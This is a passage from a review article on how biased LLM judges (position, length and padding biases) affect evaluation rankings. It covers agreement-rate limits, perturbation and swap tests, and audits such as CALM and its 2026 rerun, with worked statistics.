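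They also tested six small judges on two collections of school texts, one of reading passages that teachers compared for ease of understanding and one of student essays that people scored from 1 to 6. The judges compared pairs from 200 texts in each collection and saw each pair in both orders. The table shows how often three of the judges kept their verdicts on the reading passages when the order changed, and how well their final rankings matched the teachers'.

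| Judge | Kept verdict, all pairs | Closest quarter of pairs | Farthest quarter of pairs | Rank correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |

When the order of the two texts was swapped, Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict on most pairs, always in favour of the first text, yet it ranked the passages about as well as GPT-5.4 nano. Across the six judges and two collections, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the quarter of pairs that were farthest apart, but only 0.25 with consistency on the closest quarter, which was not statistically significant. With only 12 data points, two from each judge, the study could easily miss a moderate effect. Brocai and Becker say their results show that overall bias measures predict ranking accuracy only weakly,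 not that bias is harmless.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

This argument holds for judge A. Its reversals on close pairs favour X as often as Y, so with enough comparisons they don't change the ranking. Judge B's errors are also on close pairs, but they all favour the longer answer.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the direction of a judge's reversed verdicts matters more than how close the pairs are. For a fixed schedule of comparisons, the fitted strengths depend only on how many comparisons each item wins in total. A reversed verdict moves one win from one item to the other, whether the pair is close or far apart. Judge A's reversals move about as many wins one way as the other, while judge B's all move wins to the same side.

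Neither of Brocai and Becker's tests includes a rule that favors texts with a particular feature, such as length. In their simulation, errors depend on how far apart two items are, not on such features. They showed the real judges each pair in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie. This kept Gemma's preference for the first text from helping any particular text, but it would not have removed a preference for long texts. Brocai and Becker do say that a judge that uses length to decide close pairs is much better than one that decides close pairs well but errs on far ones. That may well be true, but the better judge can still rank systems in the wrong order.

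Brocai and Becker's results also concern individual texts, which range widely in quality. A leaderboard often has to separate systems that are nearly equal, and the judge's bias may be larger than the gap between them. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more as tasks get harder and judges improve, for example on leaderboards of closely matched models. They also note that item-level data for testing their argument on such leaderboards does not seem to exist. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five judges compared nine chatbots. Some judges came close to the human ranking, and one was far from it.

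### What an agreement rate can guarantee

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much a judge's agreement rate guarantees about a ranking. They treat every result as right or wrong, or as a win or a loss, and define the judge's bias for a system as its measured score minus its true score. With the symbols used above,

bias = (1 − q)(1 − t) − (1 − p)t

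The first product is the share of results that the judge wrongly counts in the system's favour, and the second is the share it wrongly counts against the system. The disagreement rate is their sum, and the bias is the first minus the second. In the example, both judges disagree with people on 18.5% of X's comparisons. Judge A's disagreements split evenly, 9.25 points each way, so its bias is zero. Judge B's split into 16.75 points for X and 1.75 against, a bias of 15 points in X's favour.

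If the bias is the same for every system, the ranking does not change, as Thakur and colleagues argued. But an agreement rate only weakly limits how much the bias can vary between systems. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge with an agreement rate of r can overrate a system by as much as 1 − r if the system's true score is no higher than r. This happens when all the judge's errors go in the same direction. An equivalent condition applies to underrating. Because a judge could overrate one system and underrate another, agreement alone guarantees the right order only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). With an agreement rate of 85%, that means a gap of more than 30 points. The strongest systems often differ by only a few points, so guaranteeing their order would require an agreement rate above 99% for every system.

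This is a worst case, and most judges will do better. But the same paper describes a situation in which the order reverses completely. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and marks other systems by whether they give the same answers. System S gets those 80 right and 5 more, and system T gets those 80 right and 15 more. S agrees with the judge on the 80 questions and on the 15 that both get wrong, so it scores 95. T agrees with the judge on the 80 and on the 5 that both get wrong, so it scores 85. T is 10 points better, but the judge scores it 10 points lower, because every question that a system gets right and the judge gets wrong counts against the system.

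The proof assumes that each question has only two possible answers and that the systems are right whenever the judge is right. Real systems meet the second condition only roughly. Dorner and colleagues illustrated the result on the multiple-choice test MMLU by correcting some of a Claude Sonnet model's mistakes to create better, fictional systems. They then graded them all against the answers of GPT-4, which is 84% accurate on the test, and this reversed the order of the systems. In a more realistic trial, they graded ten leading systems of July 2024 against the answers of Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate. The order changed a great deal but did not reverse.

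A less accurate judge can rank systems better. In the same study, a simulated judge that gave the right answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random ranked the systems almost perfectly. With random errors, each system loses points in proportion to its score, so with enough questions the ranking comes out right.

With enough data, a judge will rank systems correctly if its bias for each system is less than half the smallest difference between any two systems' true scores. To check this, an evaluator has to know the judge's bias for each system, which an overall agreement rate does not provide.

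### How many human labels a judge can save

Evaluators usually find that bias by collecting human labels for a sample of each system's results. They average the judge's verdicts over a large set, then add the average difference (human label minus verdict) from the labelled sample. This method, called prediction-powered inference, removes the bias on average, so a judge like B becomes usable. Its usefulness then depends on how many human labels it saves.

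Dorner and colleagues found that the number of human labels a judge can save depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels for the system being evaluated. However many verdicts the evaluator collects, an estimate from n human labels and a judge is at most as precise as one from n / (1 − ρ²) human labels alone. They also proved that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's rate of agreement with the labels is at least 50% but no higher than the system's accuracy. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed, so an evaluator who needs 2,000 labels to measure a new system precisely would still need at least 1,000.

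The theorem assumes that the correction is unbiased, that the evaluator chooses the labelled items at random, and that the method treats items as interchangeable instead of modelling what makes some questions harder. It also assumes that the method estimates the bias separately for each system, because one system's correction may not suit another. The condition on accuracy describes a judge marking a system better than itself on a task about as hard to mark as to do. Larger savings are possible when marking is much easier than doing the task, or when the system is weaker than the judge.

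Many systems on a leaderboard of pairwise comparisons do not meet that condition. X and Y in the example each have a true win rate of 50%, well below the judges' 81.5% agreement, so the general formula applies to them instead of the limit of two. It allows a saving of at most a factor of 1.7 for judge A and 1.8 for judge B when they measure X. After the correction, the biased judge is no worse than the unbiased one, because its bias is regular and can be measured with a modest number of labels.

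In tests on MMLU and MT-bench data, Dorner and colleagues found that the factor by which a judge could reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed was mostly well below two. It exceeded two only when strong judges marked a much weaker system, Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge report its confidence instead of a right-or-wrong verdict helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two for systems as strong as the judge. In the yes-or-no case where the order reverses, the limit is 1.125, so the judge reduces the number of labels needed by at most a ninth.

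High agreement does not ensure that a judge's verdicts are useful. Suppose a system answers 95% of questions correctly and a judge marks 95% of its answers correct at random, without reading them. The judge would agree with accurate human raters on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of the answers, and its bias would be zero. But its verdicts would be useless because they don't depend on which answers are right. Kappa would be zero here and would reveal the problem, although it does not distinguish judge A from judge B.

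Dorner and colleagues add that their results hold for any biased evaluator, including crowdworkers whose majority view is less accurate than the system they are grading.

### When a bias changes the order

Xu and colleagues give the condition as an inequality. Let system i be better than system j, and let j have more of the feature that the judge favours. The judge's verdicts put j first if

θi − θj < c(xj − xi)

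that is, if i's lead in quality is smaller than j's advantage from the feature. They derive this for randomized order and for a feature that is unrelated to quality across the systems. As with any systematic error, more comparisons do not correct it.

A biased judge ranks two systems wrongly only when several conditions hold. The systems must differ in the feature the judge favours, since a preference for long answers does no harm among systems that write equally long ones. The weaker system must also have more of that feature. If X is both longer than Y and better, so that people prefer it in 57% of comparisons, judge B reports about 71%, which exaggerates X's lead but gets the order right. The bias must be larger than the gap in quality, which is most likely when the systems are nearly equal. Finally, the evaluation must not correct for the bias. Randomizing the order of the answers removes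 only the effect of position.

In a benchmark by Xu and colleagues, one biased judge misranked the best answers and another did not. They built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, made five answers in each set fully correct, and padded some answers with clauses that added no content. Judges compared every pair in both orders. Llama 3.1 8B strongly favored longer answers. On average, only half of the five answers it ranked highest were fully correct, and more comparisons did not improve this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a weaker bias towards length and a strong one towards the first position, but it put all five correct answers at the top in each of three sets. The fully correct answers were clearly more accurate than the rest, and a mild bias could not overcome that margin.

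## How perturbation tests work and what they can show

A perturbation test changes one feature of an item, keeps the rest the same, and compares the judge's verdicts on the two versions. The evaluator therefore doesn't need human labels to see whether the verdict changes.

### The steps of a test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a judge favours padded answers.

1. The evaluator collects pairs of answers like those the judge will meet in use.
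2. For each pair, the evaluator tosses a coin to choose one answer and adds a paragraph that only repeats its content. Nothing else in the prompt changes.
3. People read both versions of the answer and check that the padding has not changed its quality.
4. The judge compares the original pair, then the edited pair in a separate request. It also judges the original pair a second time.
5. The evaluator counts the verdicts that changed and notes which answer gained from each change.

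The coin toss in step 2 prevents two mistakes. If the evaluator always padded the answer the judge had rejected, the verdict could only change in favour of the padded answer. If the evaluator always padded the worse answer, a judge biased against padding would keep choosing the better one and look unbiased.

### Changes that should and should not move a verdict

In an invariance test, the evaluator makes a change that should not affect the verdict, such as padding an answer, reordering the answers or adding an author's name. In an error-detection test, the evaluator adds an error to an answer, for instance by changing "chlorophyll breaks down" to "chlorophyll builds up", and expects the judge to notice.

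A judge can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A judge that always chooses the first answer won't change its verdict because of padding or a fake citation, but it will also miss every inserted error. A lenient judge has a similar problem. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes 14 models that recognized valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback.

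*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests whether a judge detects errors, without using human labels, by damaging good answers. The software cuts sentences from the end, shuffles sentences, alters numbers or deletes names, and the judge should prefer the original. Another edit repeats sentences, which makes the worse answer longer, so a judge that prefers it is rewarding length. KC acknowledges that these edits are crude and do not cover subtler faults, such as a fluent but false claim.

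### Flip rate, repeat runs and direction

The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change after an edit. Some verdicts would have changed without the edit, because a language model can give different replies to the same prompt. The evaluator therefore needs a repeat-run baseline, the share of verdicts that change when the judge is run again on the original prompt.

Suppose that of 100 pairs, 12 verdicts flip after padding and 5 flip on a plain re-run. The flip rate is then 7 points above the 5% baseline. These counts alone are weak evidence of bias. If no pair flipped in both tests, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 14% of the time.

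The direction of the flips is more informative. Suppose 11 of the 12 went to the padded answer. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, there would be 2¹², or 4,096, equally likely patterns. In 12 of them exactly one flip goes against the padded answer, and in one pattern none does. Doubling the total to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives

p = 2 × (12 + 1) / 4,096 ≈ 0.006

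So chance would produce a result this one-sided less than 1% of the time.

The evaluator can also calculate the net shift, which is 10 percentage points here because the padded answers gained 11 wins and lost 1. The net shift is larger than the 7-point excess because padding can also prevent a random flip away from the padded answer, which raises the net shift but lowers the flip rate.

A judge can change its choices often with almost no net shift in either direction. When KC swapped the order of Swahili answers, a small judge model changed its choice on 52% of pairs. If ties were rare, the published figures imply that it chose the first position both times on about 22% of pairs and the second position both times on about 30%. Without a re-run on unchanged inputs, this could be mostly noise. A judge can also be consistent but biased. Norman and colleagues found two judges with severe position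 bias, even though their reliability across repeat runs was at least 0.95.

### CALM and its 2026 rerun

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, combined many of these tests in a framework called CALM, which covers twelve biases. They include position, verbosity, authority and self-preference. Others are reactions to emotional tone, claims about what most people prefer, the name of a famous model, irrelevant remarks, and notes about the identity of an answer's author. CALM also tests whether a judge overlooks faulty reasoning, and whether its results change when it is asked to reason first or told that an answer is a revision.

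Ye and colleagues had a language model make many of the edits under written rules. An edit had to noticeably change the answer while preserving its correctness and, as far as possible, its meaning. The researchers ran the tests on six judges. Most tests used 439 or 500 samples, and some used 150.

CALM's robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after an edit, and its consistency rate is the share that stay the same when the judge is re-run without an edit. In the padding example, these rates are 88% and 95%.

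In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) repeated nine of CALM's bias tests in October 2026. They tested seven language-model judges, two from CALM's original study and five from 2026, and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text and cost far less to run. Each judge received 13,251 edited prompts once and 972 original prompts twice.

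The researchers subtracted the robustness rate from the consistency rate to get the excess. They counted a judge as biased only if the whole 95% margin of error around the excess was above 5 points. The judge in the padding example would not count as biased, because with 100 pairs the margin runs from about −1 to 15 points.

They also randomized the order of the answers, because CALM had always shown the better one first, which would make a judge that favours the first position look accurate. They added tests that put citations and padding on the better answer as well as the worse one. This brought the total to twelve tests, including one with a neutral note saying that an answer came from a software engineer.

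The table shows how often some of the judges repeated their verdicts on 439 user questions, and their average excess across the tests.

| Judge | Type | Same verdict on re-run | Average excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Language model, CALM's study | 95.9% | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | Language model, CALM's study | 95.4% | 8.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Language model, 2026 | 98.2% | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Language model, 2026 | 96.4% | 9.3 |
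| Qwen3.8-27B | Language model, 2026 | 91.1% | 8.6 |
| Perplexity Decider | Typed decision model | 100.0% | 11.2 |
| Jev 1.13 | Typed decision model | 98.2% | 10.9 |
| Solar Decide | Typed decision model | 90.5% | 7.8 |

Each of the eight typed decision models was biased in three to eight of the twelve tests, and all of them reacted to position and emotional tone. None of the five language models from 2026 met the criterion for position bias, but all five switched away from the better answer when it was padded. GPT-4o's average excess was lower than that of four of these newer models, so newer judges have not improved on every cue.

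By robustness rate alone, the median typed decision model beat the median 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests, but after subtracting chance flips it did so in only three, because typed decision models rarely change a verdict on a re-run. Solar Decide, which changed about one verdict in ten, had the fewest confirmed biases, but seven of its results were too uncertain to classify.

Notes that gave the answer's author an identity, such as "refugee", produced a median excess of 3 points among the typed decision models, while the neutral software engineer note produced 4. The models were reacting slightly to the presence of a note, which without the neutral note could have been mistaken for a reaction to identity. Lukassen and colleagues warn that this does not show that the models treat these groups fairly, since identity in real answers appears through names, dialect or topic.

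### Tools for auditing a judge

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software from RAND, a US research organization, that builds tests for a developer's own judge and benchmark. In the error-detection tests, a language model rewrites answers so that the correct verdict reverses. In the invariance tests, the model changes only spacing and indentation, paraphrases the answer, or makes it longer or shorter. People can accept, correct or reject each edit. The software also repeats identical prompts to measure random variation.

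The researchers tried it on four judges and four benchmarks. No judge was reliable on all of them, and most had more trouble scoring student essays from 1 to 6 than giving yes-or-no verdicts. But each test had only 10 to 16 items. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 violations that the software had inserted into records of AI agents at work, while the other three judges each caught 14. The confidence interval for 11 out of 16 runs from about 44% to 86%, so a difference of three violations is not enough to rank the judges.

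The software's main score is the share of edited items on which the judge gives the expected verdict. A judge that got the original wrong can therefore fail a formatting test without reacting to the formatting. To avoid this, an evaluator can compare the judge's verdicts on the original and edited versions of each item, as CALM does.

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) also describes guidance on auditing judges that Google published in October 2026. Google advises teams to run a judge several times on the same output, because large swings in its scores suggest unclear grading criteria. Teams should compare the judge's verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance. They should also use several judges, either by giving each a single criterion, such as accuracy or tone, or by having at least two models grade the same output.

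These checks would catch an erratic judge or a lenient one. But as Lagonsin describes them, none tests whether changing a feature of an answer changes the verdict. Judge B, which picked the longer answer in every close pair, could pass the first two checks. A second model may not reveal the problem either, because judges can share weaknesses. In the CALM rerun, typed decision models and the 2026 language models tended to flip their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the effects of each prompt on the two groups. An evaluator who follows Google's advice should therefore add perturbation tests.

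### When an edit changes the quality of an answer

An edit may change more than the intended feature. For example, padding an answer can make it tedious or make a difficult point easier to follow. If people would also change their minds after the edit, the AI judge's flipped verdict is not necessarily a mistake.

The rerun's largest effect has this problem. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%. But both answers in each pair were meant to be correct and complete, and the better one was better only in clarity and coherence, so an emotional rewrite that made it less clear could remove the reason to prefer it. Some rewrites changed the verdicts of almost every language-model judge and others changed almost none, which suggests that the effect depended heavily on the rewritten text. Lukassen and colleagues say that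 only human judgments of the same items could settle the question, and their study has none.

A human control group is the best remedy. The evaluator randomly assigns people to see either the original or the edited pairs, without mentioning the edit, then compares the change in their choices with the change in the judge's. If padding raises an answer's win rate by 10 points with the judge and 4 points with people, the judge reacts 6 points more strongly than people do. A July 2026 experiment on source labels used a human control.

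The 6 points measure only how much the judge differs from people, who may also reward padding. Experts with enough time to read closely are a better control for questions of fact.

Human controls are expensive because an evaluator needs nearly 400 independent judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in an answer's win rate. Ye and colleagues presented CALM's lack of human graders as an advantage, since it lowers costs and removes subjective assessments. But without human graders, researchers have to trust that the edits preserved quality.

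When a full control group is impractical, reviewers can still check the edits by reading them, although the amount of work varies widely. Dev and colleagues' reviewers accepted every edit on three benchmarks, but they had to correct 14 of the 16 agent records into which the software had inserted violations.

### Artificial edits and natural answers

A test can also exaggerate a problem by using cues that rarely occur in practice. Few real prompts tell the judge that 90% of people prefer answer B. In the rerun, every typed decision model reacted more strongly to a claimed majority of 90% than to one of 60%, so the size of the bias depended on how extreme the researchers made the cue.

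The citations in CALM are invented, and some are implausible, so a judge may be right to mark down an answer that includes one. Only a test with real citations could show whether it also marks down answers that cite sound sources.

Evaluators can make edits more realistic by copying features from actual answers. They also need natural pairs that already differ in length or formatting, which show how common and how strong these cues are in practice. Natural pairs may differ in quality too, so evaluators still need edited pairs to isolate the cue.

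### Searching for unlisted biases

CALM can find only the biases on its list. *BiasScope* uses a loop of language models to look for others. It starts with seven known biases and has a "teacher" model add them to the worse answers in a dataset. When the judge picks one of these answers, it has to explain its mistake, then expand on that explanation. The teacher reads the explanations and proposes new biases, such as a preference for unusual information. The system then inserts each proposed bias into the worse answers in a second dataset, JudgeBench, and adds it to the list for the next round if the judge's error rate rises.

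The researchers tested seven small open models and found between 14 and 48 biases in each. Error rates on JudgeBench rose by an average of 6.9 points. The researchers also report that neither longer answers nor edits that changed the correct answer caused the effects.

The system counts any increase in the error rate, however small, as confirmation of a bias. If a cue has no effect but random variation changes some verdicts, the error rate will still rise about half the time. The system would keep those cases and discard the rest, so the average increase among the biases it kept would be positive even if none were real.

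The size of this effect depends on how often verdicts change. The study by Norman and colleagues included 350 JudgeBench pairs. If a fifth of the verdicts on those pairs changed at random, chance alone would produce an average increase of about 2 points among the cues that passed. The reported 6.9 points is well above that, so most of the total is probably real. But some of the 48 biases in the weakest model may not be, and we can't tell which ones from the list alone. Testing each candidate again on new pairs would remove many false findings.

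The same problem affects any study with many tests. Eleven tests on fifteen judges make 165 comparisons, and about eight would reach the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no judge had a bias. Lukassen and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit these false findings. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th smallest of m with

0.05 × k / m

The procedure finds the largest k whose p-value meets its limit, then counts that test and every test with a smaller p-value as significant. With twelve tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0042 to pass on its own. The padding example, at 0.006, would fail if the other eleven tests found nothing, but would pass if a second test had a p-value of 0.0083 or less. Lukassen and colleagues did not correct their 5-point rule for multiple tests, so their counts of biased judges are less reliable than their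 significance tests.

### From a flip rate to a ranking error

How far a bias moves a ranking depends on how often each system shows the cue. Suppose a padded answer's win rate rises by 10 points against an unpadded one, as in the example. System X pads 60% of its answers and system Y pads 20%, independently of each other. Only X's answer is padded in 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, of comparisons, and only Y's in 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. If padding cancels out when both answers have it, X's win rate changes by

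10 × (0.48 − 0.08) = 4 points

The difference in brackets is always the gap between the two padding rates, here 0.60 − 0.20. The effect of a bias on a ranking is therefore roughly the judge's sensitivity to the cue (the net shift) multiplied by the difference in how often the systems show that cue.

| Cue | Net shift | X shows it | Y shows it | Change in X's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding, used more by X | 10 points | 60% | 20% | +4 points |
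| Padding, used equally | 10 points | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Strong but rare cue | 40 points | 2% | 0% | +0.8 points |
| Weak but constant cue | 5 points | 100% | 0% | +5 points |

A flip rate provides neither number. If 12 verdicts flip and 6 go each way, the net shift is zero.

A 4-point change in win rate would make two equally good systems finish 54 to 46, a gap of about 28 Elo points. A change of that size in X's favor would put X ahead of a better system Y if people preferred Y in fewer than 54% of comparisons. Xu and colleagues give the same inequality in Bradley-Terry strengths instead of win rates.

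Sensitivity also depends on the test pairs. In most of the rerun's tests, typed decision models flipped 30% of verdicts they had given a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of verdicts above 0.9. Testing a judge on pairs with an obvious winner will therefore underestimate its sensitivity on a leaderboard of nearly equal systems. CALM's mathematics and science pairs are easy in this way, and almost every judge in the rerun picked the intended answer on them more than 90% of the time. Testing the judge on edited copies of the leaderboard systems' answers would give a more relevant estimate.

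## Experiments that change the order of the answers

Swapping the order of two answers is the simplest perturbation test because it leaves their text unchanged. If the judge changes its verdict more often after a swap than when re-run on the same order, it is sensitive to order. The evaluator doesn't need a human control group to confirm this.

### Measuring a swap test

Researchers mainly use two measures. The first is position consistency, the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders; the flip rate is the remaining share. The second is how far the win rate of the answer shown first, counted over both orders, is from 50%.

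The two can disagree. Suppose judges C and D each compare 100 pairs in both orders and never call a tie.

| | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the same answer wins in both orders | 80 | 80 |
| Pairs where whichever answer comes first wins | 20 | 10 |
| Pairs where whichever answer comes second wins | 0 | 10 |
| Position consistency | 80% | 80% |
| First answer's win rate | 60% | 50% |
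| Distance from 50% | 10 points | 0 points |

A pair with a consistent winner gives one win to each position, so judge C's first answers win 80 + 40 = 120 of 200 comparisons. Judge D's flips towards the first answer and towards the second cancel out, so its distance from an even split is zero, although it contradicts itself on a fifth of the pairs. Its flips may be random, or it may favour different positions on different questions. Repeating the comparisons in each order would show which. Without ties, the distance can never exceed half the flip rate.

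Swaps also make it possible to separate quality from position. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, describe a judge's preference for answer X with a quality term θ and a position term β. The log-odds that the judge prefers X are

2θ + 2β when X comes first

2θ − 2β when X comes second

Adding the two lines removes β, and subtracting them removes θ. Suppose a judge prefers X in 80% of repeated runs when X comes first (odds of 4 to 1) and in 50% when it comes second (1 to 1). Quality alone then gives X odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. Coming first doubles those odds, and coming second halves them. An evaluator who tried only the first order would see 80% and could not tell how much of that preference was due to position.

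The same problem affects question-level results. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that the first answer won most runs on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge and on 17 with GPT-4.1-mini. Chance could easily produce the second result, yet both judges showed a significant position effect on 24 of the 29 questions. If the runs for each question used both orders, GPT-4.1-mini resembles judge D. If they used only one order, the effect could mean that one answer was better.

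### Early results

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 twice on the first part of each MT-bench question to get two similar answers, then showed each pair to three judges in both orders.

| Judge | Consistent after a swap | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

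This was a hard test, because even people could not always tell the answers apart. But the judges could have called a tie, as they always did when the two answers were identical.

Claude-v1's preference for the first answer was partly a preference for the name "Assistant A". The prompt called the answers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", so swapping their positions also swapped their labels. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer on only 11.2% of questions and the second on 28.7%. GPT-4's results barely changed. The researchers suspected that position bias comes from the training data or from the left-to-right way these models process text, but they tested neither idea.

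Changing only the order of the answers could also change which system won. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the open model Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT and with Alpaca-13B on 80 questions. The judge scored both answers from 1 to 10 in a single reply.

| Judge | Vicuna-13B's opponent | Vicuna-13B's wins when first | Vicuna-13B's wins when second | Questions where the result changed |
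|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |

When ChatGPT judged Vicuna-13B's answers against ChatGPT's, Vicuna-13B won on 66 of 80 questions if its answer always came second, but on only two if its answer always came first. The prompt had told the judge to make sure that order did not affect its judgment.

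GPT-4 favoured the first answer in both studies, but GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, favoured the second answer in Wang and colleagues' study and the first in Zheng and colleagues'. The prompts may explain this difference, since Wang and colleagues asked the judge for scores before explanations, while Zheng and colleagues asked for explanations first. The answers also differed, because one study compared different systems and the other compared two replies from the same model.

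### Fifteen judges on 22 tasks

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in a third paper titled *Judging the Judges*, tested whether a judge consistently favors the same position. Fifteen judges compared answers from about 40 models on 22 tasks, in more than 150,000 evaluations. On MT-bench, they compared answers from 30 models with those from Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, a software development benchmark, they compared answers from ten models with human solutions. The researchers repeated a sample of the prompts three times, and most judges were stable enough across these repeats that chance could not explain the effect of swapping the answers.

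Each judge received a consistency rate and a direction score, which runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first answer to 1 for a judge that always picks the second.

| Judge | MT-bench consistency | MT-bench direction | DevBench consistency | DevBench direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 0.01 | 76% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 0.02 | 83% | −0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | −0.05 | 89% | −0.03 |
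| GPT-4o | 76% | −0.12 | 80% | −0.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 0.18 | 23% | 0.75 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no preference for either position on MT-bench but leaned towards the second answer on DevBench. GPT-4 leaned towards the first answer only on DevBench. A team that measures a judge's position bias on chat questions therefore can't assume the result will hold for code.

The length of the prompt and the answers had little effect. Shi and colleagues found that the gap in quality between the answers mattered much more, and that judges were most consistent when one system was clearly better. But they measured that gap by the systems' win rates under the same judge and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. If a judge contradicts itself on 40% of a system's comparisons, the system's win rate must lie between 20% and 80%, which rules out a large gap. The calculation therefore produces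 part of the relationship by itself. Wang and colleagues' similar finding has a related weakness, because they used the judge's own scores to measure the gap. The pattern is still plausible, and Brocai and Becker's judges also changed their verdicts mostly on close pairs.

### Lists of three answers

Shi and colleagues also had four judges pick the best of three answers. They showed each set in three orders, so that every answer appeared once in each position, and counted a judge as consistent on a set only if it chose the same winner all three times. GPT-4o was consistent on 68% of sets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 67%, Gemini 1.5 Pro on 55% and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 34%.

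All four judges had been more consistent on pairs, but three verdicts are less likely to match than two. A judge that independently picks the better answer 90% of the time will be consistent on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²) and on about 73% of sets of three. By this rough calculation, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no worse on lists than their results on pairs would predict. GPT-3.5 Turbo's consistency fell from 70% on pairs to 34% on lists, far below the predicted 55% or so. The test used only nine answering models, so it provides little evidence about longer lists.

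### The 2026 audit of 21 judges

Norman and colleagues measured position bias on MT-bench as the distance between the first answer's win rate and 50%. They separately calculated flip rates and repeat-run reliability for 17 of the judges. A reliability of 1 means the judge always gives the same verdict on an unchanged prompt.

| Judge | Distance from 50% | Flip rate, MT-bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Repeat-run reliability, MT-bench |
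|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

Qwen 3 8B had the largest distance and the highest reliability. A judge that always chose the first answer would repeat its verdicts perfectly, so an evaluator who checks only whether verdicts are stable could select the most biased judge. The high reliability also means that Qwen's flips were not noise. On JudgeBench, 98.7% of its verdicts matched its majority verdict, yet it changed its choice on more than a third of the items when the order of the answers changed.

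MiniMax M2.7 flipped about as often as Qwen on MT-bench, but its distance from 50% was a tenth as large. Like judge D, it must have flipped in both directions, and its lower reliability suggests that some of the flips were random.

The distances need some caution because, for nine of the 17 judges, including Qwen, the published distance is more than half the published flip rate. That is impossible if every verdict names a winner and both figures cover the same items. Ties could explain the discrepancy, because the published formula doesn't specify how to count them. If ties count toward the total number of comparisons, a judge with no position preference that declares a tie in 10% of them would pick the first answer 45% of the time and have a distance of 0.05. The flip rates don't have this problem and support the same conclusion about Qwen.

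Norman and colleagues predicted that three models designed to reason at length, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, would all have a distance below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. But the researchers had switched off reasoning in the other two, while Gemini 3.1 Pro could still use up to 128 tokens (word pieces) to reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the lowest distance of all, had the same limit, and the much more biased Gemini 2.5 Flash had reasoning switched off. Reasoning may therefore reduce position bias, although the two Gemini 2.5 models also differ in other ways.

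Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 7.7% of MT-bench pairs in Norman and colleagues' audit but on about 20% in Shi and colleagues' study. Shi and colleagues used a setting that makes replies more random, while Norman and colleagues used the least random one. The pairs also differed because Shi and colleagues compared every system with Vicuna-13B. A published flip rate therefore depends on the pairs and settings as well as the judge.

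### Judges of late 2026

In the CALM rerun by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the answers changed the 2026 language models' verdicts at most 6 percentage points more often than re-running the comparison did. All the typed decision models were sensitive to order, including Perplexity Decider, which is built on one of those language models, Qwen3.8-27B. The difference might come from the short explanation the language models wrote before their verdicts, or from the further training the decision models had gone through.

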